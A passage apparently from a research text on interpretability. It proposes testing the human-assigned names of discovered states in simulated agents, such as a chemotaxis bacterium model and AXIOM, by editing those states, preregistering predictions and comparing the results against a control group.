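Reversing the simulated bacterium's preferences comes close to this kind of test. Tschantz and colleagues expected the change to affect which transitions the agents learned about, and it did. But they made the change before the agents learned, and they had named the preference themselves. Repairing AXIOM after the colours changed also relied on named variables. Neither experiment edited a discovered state to check someone's interpretation of it.

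An edit to a discovered state has to distinguish between rival names for it. The bacterium's "rising" state could equally mean "facing the source", since in that simulation the concentration rises whenever the agent faces the source. Deleting the state would have the same effect under either name. A reader sometimes has to change the simulated world as well as the model. Here, adding a second source would separate the two names, because the concentration could then fall even while the agent faced the first source.

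Duplicate states can also hide each other's effects. If two states represent the same style of handwriting, removing one may change nothing because the other still represents that style. A reader might wrongly conclude that the removed state had no role. Removing each state alone and then both together would show whether one compensates for the other.

To make the test fair, readers should write down their predictions before anyone runs the edited agent. If each edit has two equally likely outcomes, someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. A second group should make the same predictions knowing the game and each edit, but without seeing how the model's states behave. If they do just as well, the names have added nothing. Simulated agents suit this kind of experiment because researchers can copy one exactly, edit the copy and run both from the same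 starting point.
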